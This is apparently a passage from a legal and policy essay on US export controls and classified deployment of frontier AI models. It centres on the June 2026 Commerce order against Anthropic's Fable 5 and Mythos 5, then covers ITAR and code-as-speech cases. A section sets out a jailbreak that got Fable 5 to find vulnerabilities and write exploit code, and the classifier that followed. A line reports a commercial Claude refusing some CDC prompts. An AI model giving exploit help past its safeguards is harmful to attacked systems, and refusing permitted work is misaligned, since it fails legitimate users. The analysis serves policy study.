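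She then reads the training code. Showing her source code is also a deemed export to Canada, and it too probably needs no license today. There would be no export if the lab had already posted the code publicly, or if she ran only a compiled version in the office.

A foreign national who only types prompts sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. On the traditional view of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the lab therefore releases nothing to her, although an answer that explained how to make a controlled item might be an exception. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a license even for prompting, if the model ran in a different place from where she was and the Secretary made the necessary finding about risk.

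If she took the weights home to Toronto on a laptop, that would be an ordinary export. If she had been born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, the deemed export would still be to Canada. If she got a green card, the lab could show her any of its technology without that counting as an export.

### From a nationality rule to a secrecy rule

These rules have little effect inside a lab as long as its weights and code can be exported to most countries without a license. A new entry on the control list or an is-informed letter could change that overnight. The June letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

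If a team had ten engineers, and three were work-visa holders from countries for which BIS now requires a license, the lab would have to keep those three out of the shared code and the folder with the weights. Because speech can be a release, it would also have to keep them out of design meetings, and the other seven could not answer their technical questions. If the order also covered use of the model, the lab would have to check its software tools, because Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee may reach a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that passes on prompts and code.

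A lab with foreign staff on every team might find this division unworkable. It could apply for licenses and wait, move the project to a team of citizens and permanent residents, or stop using the model. Any of these would hide the work from some of the people who built it, including safety researchers, even though no official had classified it.

This secrecy is narrower than classification. The seven remaining engineers need no security clearance, and export law lets them discuss the method with any other American in the United States, although their employment contracts probably do not. The lab could remove the restriction by publishing the method, since published technology is outside the EAR. BIS might send a letter forbidding publication, but that order would be much easier to challenge in court as a prior restraint than a limit on which employees may open a file.

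## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department first used export law to restrict access to an AI model on June 12, 2026. The order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. They are two versions of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

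### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, in a private letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company now needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

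The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the two models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

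Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, therefore remained unavailable even to American consumers for the next few days.

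Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

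### The is-informed letter

Lutnick imposed the license requirement through an is-informed letter, without issuing a public rule. Such a requirement binds the company as soon as the letter arrives, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal, take comments or tell the company's competitors.

BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned particular customers that might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and they often came before broader public restrictions. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreign person, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

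BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the procedure before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review applications for export licenses, so it is easier for the Commerce Department to impose a restriction by letter than for a company to get a license afterward.

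### A rule about military intelligence

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of a set of controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) created after Congress told the president to restrict Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services. Under the text on BIS's website, the bureau may require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of either of two outcomes:

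- Someone uses the item in a "military-intelligence end use", such as developing or operating certain weapons to support a military intelligence service, in one of the listed countries.
- The item reaches a military intelligence service of one of those countries, wherever that service is working.

The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus those in two other groups that include Iran and North Korea. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users could obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

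Commerce has a reasonable argument that this rule can reach beyond the listed countries. The rule covers any item subject to the regulations, so it can cover closed weights even though they have no entry on the control list. It also covers diversion, which could happen if a Russian military hacker opened an account from Portugal under a false name. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis. But it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of end use, "without precedent".

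The worldwide ban is hard to reconcile with the words "specific exports". Commerce could say that exports of two named models are specific enough. But then BIS could ban all foreign sales of almost any useful online product, because a spy might sign up under a false name, and the list of countries would hardly matter. The risk of false names also does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, whose identities the company knows. The rule would better support a narrower letter, such as one requiring identity checks before foreign customers could use the models.

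The citation also made it harder for Anthropic to get a license, because officials review applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. If they had followed that policy, they would probably have refused even an application to serve a hospital in Canada.

### A power over emerging technology

The other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". According to Dawn, an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

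This section fits a private letter well, but it lets Commerce control only technology that an interagency process has already identified, and that process must include a period for public comment. Officials could not have completed such a process for these two models in the three days between their release and the letter. Commerce would have to argue that an earlier process had identified a broader category of AI technology that included them.

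Kessler's testimony that no interagency review was necessary is therefore plausible for the military-intelligence rule, which does not mention one, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817. Four members of the House, two from each party, had raised the same objection in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what authority it had to bypass that process.

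Section 4817 also requires the department to consider which countries already face export restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a rule that treated Canada and North Korea alike.

Another limit in section 4817 may matter more for AI. Commerce may not use the section to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, including "informational materials", a category Congress created to protect the exchange of information with other countries. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this as a limit on economic sanctions that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 applies it to the power that Lutnick cited. A court would have had to decide whether a model that produces text on request counts as informational material, as a book does, or is more like a tool.

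### Whether using a model is an export

Even with a valid power to require licenses, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. In opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as a service that the export rules did not cover.

The key sentence in Lutnick's first letter referred to exports and transfers "of the Mythos or Fable models" and did not mention prompts. Read alongside BIS's earlier opinions, it might have covered only the weights and code, in which case Anthropic could have complied by withholding those from foreign staff, without cutting off customers. Anthropic read it as a ban on all foreign access, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, the company had good reason not to rely on the narrower reading. Lutnick's second letter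 also suggests that officials meant the broader one, because it refers to permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5.

Alan Rozenshtein made the best-known case for the government three days after the order, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He called the order's legal authority plausible, but he was much more confident about some parts than others. He thought the weights were most clearly covered, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. He also thought answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. He found it "far from clear" that remote use was an export at all. He thought a complete ban on foreign access could be justified only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could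 not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter's text on June 16. The later Harvard Law Review essay argues that the text does not support the theory about answers. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. Answers that a model has not yet written are at most potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Mayer Brown similarly points out that Lutnick did not name any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

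The government would probably reply that rivals could use the answers for distillation. The essay's comparison with object code, which is exempt from the deemed-export rule, rebuts this only for foreign nationals inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. The government's position is therefore somewhat stronger for users abroad, though even they receive only answers, not a copy of the program. Distillation also takes a huge number of prompts, so it could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it is a poor reason to cut off someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet. The officials' main public complaint was about hacking, not distillation.

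Anthropic also had a possible but weak defense. The essay suggests that the exclusion for published software might protect a model so widely used, but Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code of Fable 5, and it sold access on its own terms.

The government would not have found an easy substitute in another law either. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which shows that officials can restrict a remote service when they have the right statute. But sanctions law protects informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The order's legal support was firmest for foreign employees with access to the weights, the smallest group it affected, and much weaker for cutting off ordinary users.

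### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The case for a precautionary ban depends on how badly Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about the problem, according to *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026).

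Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

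Anthropic gave a very different account in its June 12 statement. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30, after reviewing Amazon's report, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

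Both sides therefore agree that someone got past the safeguards, but they disagree about whether this gave attackers anything new. Anthropic has the better public evidence, because it named other models that could do the same work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Still, Anthropic had the most to gain from calling the problem minor, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning is hard to dismiss as a commercial attack.

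To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not fully explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and only a small group of users. Semafor also reported a concern that Mythos had gone to partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would fit the fear of diversion better than the jailbreak does.

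Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what level of protection would have satisfied the department on June 12.

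### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. The San Jose company used Fable 5 to build its drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

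According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 export statute, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, allow. Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials. It said its losses were immediate and irreparable because a small company could not catch up once competitors had moved ahead.

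Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful. This could easily happen again, because a short order can do most of its damage before a court rules, and a customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once the government withdraws the order.

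### What the order hid

The order made the models unavailable to most people but did not make any technical information secret from them, because Anthropic had always kept the weights private. Until June 26, however, the company could not show its foreign staff the weights of its newest models or let them work with those models, even to repair the safeguards.

Most of the new secrecy concerned the government's own decision:

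| Part of the decision | What the public learned | What remained private |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Reporters obtained all three letters | The Commerce Department did not announce the first one |
| The evidence | Anthropic described Amazon's findings | The government's own evaluation |
| The standard | Officials feared diversion to military intelligence | How capable or how easy to jailbreak a model must be |
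| The approved partners | Their approximate number | The criteria for choosing them |
| Anthropic's promises | Their general subjects | Their specific terms |

An is-informed letter imposes much less secrecy than a patent secrecy order. No reported clause stopped Anthropic from talking about the letter, and the company announced it the same night. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality and chosen to stay silent, Americans might not have noticed anything.

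Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, which was a good reason to withhold some of the evidence. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick offered to hear that evidence in a classified meeting. Keeping the standard private is much harder to defend, because other developers cannot meet a standard they do not know. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy for the Trump administration, complained that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models with specified technical features into its temporary control category, which would give every company the same public threshold.

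The uncertainty also gives the government influence over companies that have never received a letter. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether officials could make the next lab take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew that if they did not take part, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

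## Arms-export rules for military AI models and their technical data

The Commerce Department's export rules mainly cover technology with civilian uses. Weapons fall under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department issues under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) grants the licenses. A lab that only sells a chatbot to the public may never have dealt with the DDTC, but one that adapts a model for missiles, drones or a foreign army probably has to deal with it.

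### The Munitions List

The regulations apply to items on the US Munitions List, known as defense articles. The list has 21 categories, from firearms to spacecraft. The State Department tries to limit the list to items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage, plus inherently military firearms.

Each category also covers the related technical data and defense services. Technical data is the information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and software directly related to one. Under eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, it also includes any information under a patent secrecy order. On its face, this means a secrecy order on a lab's training method would bring that method under the ITAR too, even if the method had nothing to do with weapons.

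A defense service is help that an American gives a foreign person with tasks such as designing, repairing or using a defense article. Training foreign forces is also a defense service.

Many entries cover only items "specially designed" for a weapon. BIS explains that the State and Commerce Departments use essentially the same two-step definition, called "catch and release." According to CustomsMobile, which reprints the regulations, the first step catches software if its development gave it the properties responsible for a listed capability, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The second step releases software that its maker developed for general purposes, or for both listed and unlisted products. The maker must be able to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

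A company that is unsure whether arms-export rules cover its product can file a commodity-jurisdiction request. Under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the product's form, function, performance and history. It must give the company a preliminary response within 10 working days. If the company has no final answer after 45 days, it may request expedited processing. It can appeal the decision to two higher-ranking State Department officials.

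The last category is a catch-all. The director of one State Department office can use it to add any unlisted article temporarily, until the department amends the proper category, and the regulations set no deadline for the amendment. The article must again provide a critical military or intelligence advantage, and officials must consider what it does and how other countries control it. The department is not known to have used this power on an AI model. It could try to add a model exceptionally good at breaking into military networks, for example, and the result would resemble the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. But officials would have to explain why a product that millions of people use for office work belongs on a list of weapons.

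### How the ITAR are stricter than the dual-use rules

| | Dual-use rules | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| License | Only for some items, destinations and users | For every foreign destination, unless an exemption applies |
| Registration | None | Required even of most manufacturers that never export |
| Help to foreigners | Restricted in limited cases | Restricted whenever it is a defense service |
| Posting on an open website | Counts as publication | Not among the listed forms of publication |
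| Research meant for publication | Excluded, including company research | Excluded only at American universities and colleges |

The ITAR also have no equivalent of the dual-use exemption that lets foreign staff receive compiled programs. A defense article stays under the ITAR after a company builds it into an ordinary product, unless a rule provides otherwise.

The State Department may refuse or revoke a license whenever it considers this "advisable", and its regulations exclude such decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Information in license applications is secret by default, apart from the countries, types and quantities involved. According to the Second Circuit's *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

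Like the dual-use rules, however, the ITAR ordinarily let Americans share unclassified information with one another inside the United States.

### Models built for a weapon

The ITAR most clearly cover a model that a company builds or tunes for a listed weapon. eCFR's *§ 121.1 The United States Munitions List* includes guidance systems specially designed for missiles, flight control systems that let drones swarm without human input, and software specially designed to collect or analyze radio signals for intelligence purposes. A model that does one of these jobs probably falls under the ITAR, even if it uses the same architecture as a commercial chatbot.

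Other entries are harder to apply, such as one covering software that "can be used to model or simulate" battle management or the effects of listed weapons. It omits the words "specially designed", so read literally, it could cover any frontier model that can run a war game. The DDTC is unlikely to adopt that reading, because it would also cover an ordinary spreadsheet. If the DDTC did adopt it, the general-purpose exclusion would not protect a developer.

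Another entry covers experimental electronic systems that the Defense Department pays for, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. It is unclear whether a model alone counts as an electronic system, but a careful developer would ask for the dual-use wording in the contract anyway.

### Models trained on technical data

Unpublished missile drawings remain technical data when a company puts them in a training set, so showing the set to a foreign engineer requires approval. It is less clear whether the finished weights also become technical data. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* describes the status of weights, algorithms and training data as a complex question for defense startups. The Swedish research institute SIPRI writes that export controls may apply to all three.

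The government could rely on the rule that defense articles remain controlled when built into other products, because the regulations define "defense article" to include technical data. A developer would reply that training does not store documents in a model the way a factory installs a part. The better test is probably whether someone can extract the controlled information. If a model reproduces controlled drawings on request, giving a foreigner the weights is much like giving them the drawings. The weights do not seem to reveal technical data if nobody can extract any, but the regulations do not set out this test or specify how hard someone must try before concluding that extraction is impossible.

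Under the encryption rule, a company may store unclassified technical data in most foreign countries without a license if the data stays encrypted from end to end. But running a controlled model there would ordinarily require decrypting its weights, which counts as a release.

### Answers as technical data

A model's answers might also give controlled information to a foreign user who has no access to its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the ITAR already apply to such answers, because the definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. This reading is sound and matches Alan Rozenshtein's theory about answers under the dual-use rules.

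The Law Reform Institute tested the idea with an expert who used to analyze commodity-jurisdiction cases for the DDTC. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one weapons category. But nobody built anything to check the answers, and the institute has not named the categories, so outsiders cannot judge how far the answers went beyond an engineering textbook.

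The definition of technical data excludes general engineering principles and information in the public domain. Just Security argues that the public-domain exclusion often does not cover AI output, because a model can combine scattered facts into something no one has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication.

The developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who may use the model. Just Security adds that civil liability is strict, so a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer. The Second Circuit, however, expressly took no position on whether civil penalties require a particular state of mind.

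A developer cannot easily comply with these rules. Deciding whether one document is technical data can take an expert hours, and the developer cannot reliably determine a chatbot user's nationality. Refusing every question about aerospace or electronics would make the chatbot much less useful to students and civilian engineers. Compliance is easier inside a lab, although internal models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. The lab can log prompts, screen staff and train them under a technology control plan, as defense contractors do.

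Just Security reported in late 2025 that neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had given authoritative guidance on how export rules apply to AI answers. The State Department appears to have issued none since. A company can ask the DDTC for an advisory opinion, but the opinion does not bind the department.

### Help for a foreign military

A company may need approval even if its model is not on the Munitions List. For example, engineers who help a foreign air force connect a commercial model to a bomber's targeting system are helping a foreign person modify or use a defense article. Their company would normally need a technical assistance agreement, a contract that the DDTC approves in advance.

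Training foreign forces counts as well, and the definition includes "military advice" and instruction through "media of all kinds", so it could cover a course on using a chatbot for battlefield planning. It is much less clear that a company furnishes military advice whenever a foreign officer asks its public chatbot about tactics, since the company does not know about the conversation.

It is also uncertain whether using publicly available information can count as a defense service. In 2013 the department stated that a defense service involves technical data, so using public information would not be one. But the definition lists assistance separately from the supply of technical data. The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition after a review of activities by Americans that give a critical military or intelligence advantage but are not covered by the rules. In June 2026, eCFR's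 *§ 120.32 Defense service* still opened with the old wording.

### A general model tuned on missile data

Suppose an American contractor obtains the weights of a general model and fine-tunes a copy on unpublished test data from a missile's guidance system. The tuned model will help engineers improve the missile.

The test data is technical data, but the base weights almost certainly are not, because the lab developed them for general use and should have the documents to prove it. One customer's military project does not change how the lab developed them, so the lab can keep selling the base model abroad under the dual-use rules.

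The tuned weights are probably technical data because they are software directly related to a missile. If the contractor installed them in the missile to steer it, they would probably be part of a specially designed guidance system instead. Either way, the contractor needs approval before giving them to a foreign engineer, even for a non-military use such as summarizing emails. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The contractor could then treat the adapter and the combined model as controlled, but not the base weights.

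Each of the model's answers needs its own assessment. Unpublished settings for the guidance system are technical data, but a textbook explanation of feedback control is not. If the contractor lets a foreign engineer use the model to improve a missile, it is probably also providing a defense service, even if the engineer only types prompts.

It is unclear whether the rules would control a model tuned only on published missile papers. The training set would not be controlled, but the tuned weights might still count as software directly related to a missile. A commodity-jurisdiction request could resolve the question. If the data were classified, as it might be for a government-specific version of a model, the contractor would have a much weaker case against control, because the list covers missile components that a company develops using classified information.

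### Code as speech

People who wanted to publish code or weapon designs have challenged these controls as prior restraints. They have won some important points, but no lasting appellate ruling that the licensing system is unconstitutional.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, when encryption was on the Munitions List. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the ITAR's licensing rules for encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Clinton then moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because the rules gave officials too much discretion and provided too little court review. But the court withdrew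 that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may regulate code for what it does, if the restriction serves a substantial interest and is not much broader than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

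*Junger* helps a lab that wants to publish its training code more than one that wants to publish weights, because people can read source code but cannot read billions of learned numbers in the same way. A model's answers in ordinary English look more like speech than weights do, though whose speech they are is debatable. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, accept only that the First Amendment may give algorithms or outputs some protection.

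Defense Distributed posted files for 3D-printing a pistol in 2013 and removed them after the DDTC warned that they might be technical data. It sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules during the case, because files posted online in the meantime could not be recalled, and did not decide the free-speech question. The government settled in 2018, several states challenged the settlement, and officials later moved such files to the Commerce Department, which kept controls on them. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing that move under ordinary administrative law. A developer whose model was added to the Munitions List would therefore probably need a constitutional argument to challenge the listing in court.

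In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit also rejected a First Amendment defense, upholding the conviction of an engineer who had tried to send naval technical data to China. That precedent would weigh heavily against someone who secretly sent model weights tuned for missile work abroad, but less against a researcher who published a paper about them.

### Does publication need permission?

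The ITAR do not apply to information in the public domain, which they define as published information available to the public through any of eight channels. These include bookstores, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, university research, and public release in any form after a government agency approves it.

In 2015 the State Department proposed an amendment to its arms-export rules stating that technical data released without authorization is not in the public domain, and described this as an existing requirement. Export Law Blog objected that the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls had argued a very different position in *Bernstein*. The department never adopted the amendment, but it defended the same view in court against Stagg, a law firm that wanted to use published technical data in its talks and teaching materials.

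The Second Circuit rejected that view in 2020. It held that information in bookstores and libraries is in the public domain whether or not an official approved its release. Merely collecting such information does not bring it back under control, although changing its technical content does. Since Stagg was free to do what it had described, the court dismissed the case without ruling on the First Amendment.

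The decision leaves open two questions that matter for AI. The government argued that an expert who combines public data to apply it to a weapon can create new technical data. The court did not need to decide this because Stagg only wanted to teach. A model that turns scattered papers into a working guidance design is closer to the government's example. The case also concerned information that was already public. Someone who publishes technical data for the first time may be exporting it to every foreign reader, even if later readers can share it freely.

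The court also left open whether posting information on the internet puts it in the public domain. Export Law Blog reports that the DDTC once denied that online pictures were in the public domain, because the ITAR's definition does not mention the internet. A company that posted the missile-tuned weights on an open website without approval might therefore not free them from the ITAR, and would risk prosecution for an unlicensed export.

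## Frontier models on classified defense and intelligence networks

Classified contracts, unlike export rules, bind only the labs that sign them, but they impose stricter secrecy. The government controls the questions its staff type into a model on a classified network, so it can classify those questions along with the answers, logs and test results. The company still owns the original weights and can keep selling the same model to the public.

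### Impact Levels

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, assigns each cloud system an Impact Level based on the most sensitive data it may hold. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because the department merged them into Levels 2 and 4.

| Level | Data the system may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects |
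| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified data from national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| "7" | Usually understood to mean Top Secret |

The highest level in the War Department's cloud security rules is Level 6, but officials and contractors informally use "Level 7" for Top Secret systems. The department also used the term in a May 2026 announcement without defining it.

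A rating covers the security of the hosting, such as who can log in and how the system separates military data from other customers' data. It does not mean the model's answers are reliable. Anthropic's Claude models received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. For classified work, a company also needs a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months to get.

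### How a model gets onto an isolated network

Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so their users cannot send prompts to a lab's ordinary servers. Somebody has to install a copy of the model inside. There are three common ways to do this:

- A cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon, hosts the model in separate data centers that it runs for classified work.
- A defense contractor, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, builds the model into its own software. The lab may then have no direct contract with the military, and its usage rules apply through its agreement with the contractor.
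- The lab signs its own agreement with the department, although the model may still run on a cloud company's machines.

The California ruling describes in unusual detail how Claude is deployed. After Anthropic hands over the model, the cloud companies and the department test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in place, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department can update it only by installing a newly trained model.

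Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Classification therefore hides the model's use from Anthropic as well as from the public. Anthropic will learn of a dangerous answer on a Secret network only if the government or a contractor reports it.

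### Deployments from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft announced the first of these deployments in May 2024, telling Bloomberg it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud for American intelligence agencies. Microsoft described the model as static, meaning it could read users' files but did not learn from them. About 10,000 people could in theory get access. The company did not publish a price or identify the agencies.

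That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's Level 6 system on Amazon's cloud. They gave general examples of its uses, such as sorting large amounts of data and reviewing documents, but did not give a contract value.

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it. In June the department awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it made awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to integrate AI across the department. The ceilings do not show how much the department spent or how much of the work was classified.

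OpenAI reached a separate agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published parts of it the next day. On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to provide AI on Level 6 and Level 7 systems for "lawful operational use". The department did not publish the agreements' values. The list includes both model developers and companies that mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so it does not show how many different models the military will run.

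The same announcement gives far more detail about GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Over 1.3 million people had used it within five months, writing tens of millions of prompts. The department published no comparable figures for the classified systems.

| Deployment | Contract text made public | Uses made public | Test results or incidents made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud (2024) | None known | General examples | None known |
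| Claude through Palantir and Amazon (2024) | Some usage limits, through a lawsuit | General examples, and permitted uses through the lawsuit | One disputed conversation about an operation |
| Awards to four labs (2025) | None known beyond short descriptions | Broad purposes | None known from classified work |
| OpenAI's agreement (February 2026) | Excerpts | Mainly the prohibited ones | None known |
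| Agreements with eight companies (May 2026) | None known | Broad purposes | None known |

The most informative disclosures came from court papers in Anthropic's lawsuit. They show that by January 2026 the military's version of the usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. According to the papers, an Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation, which the ruling does not identify. The Pentagon described this as questioning the operation. Before the dispute peaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

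The lack of published incidents is therefore weak evidence that the models have worked well. Anthropic testified that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, but customers who keep their prompts secret may also keep some failures secret. The one failure discussed at length in the lawsuit involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

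### OpenAI's published terms

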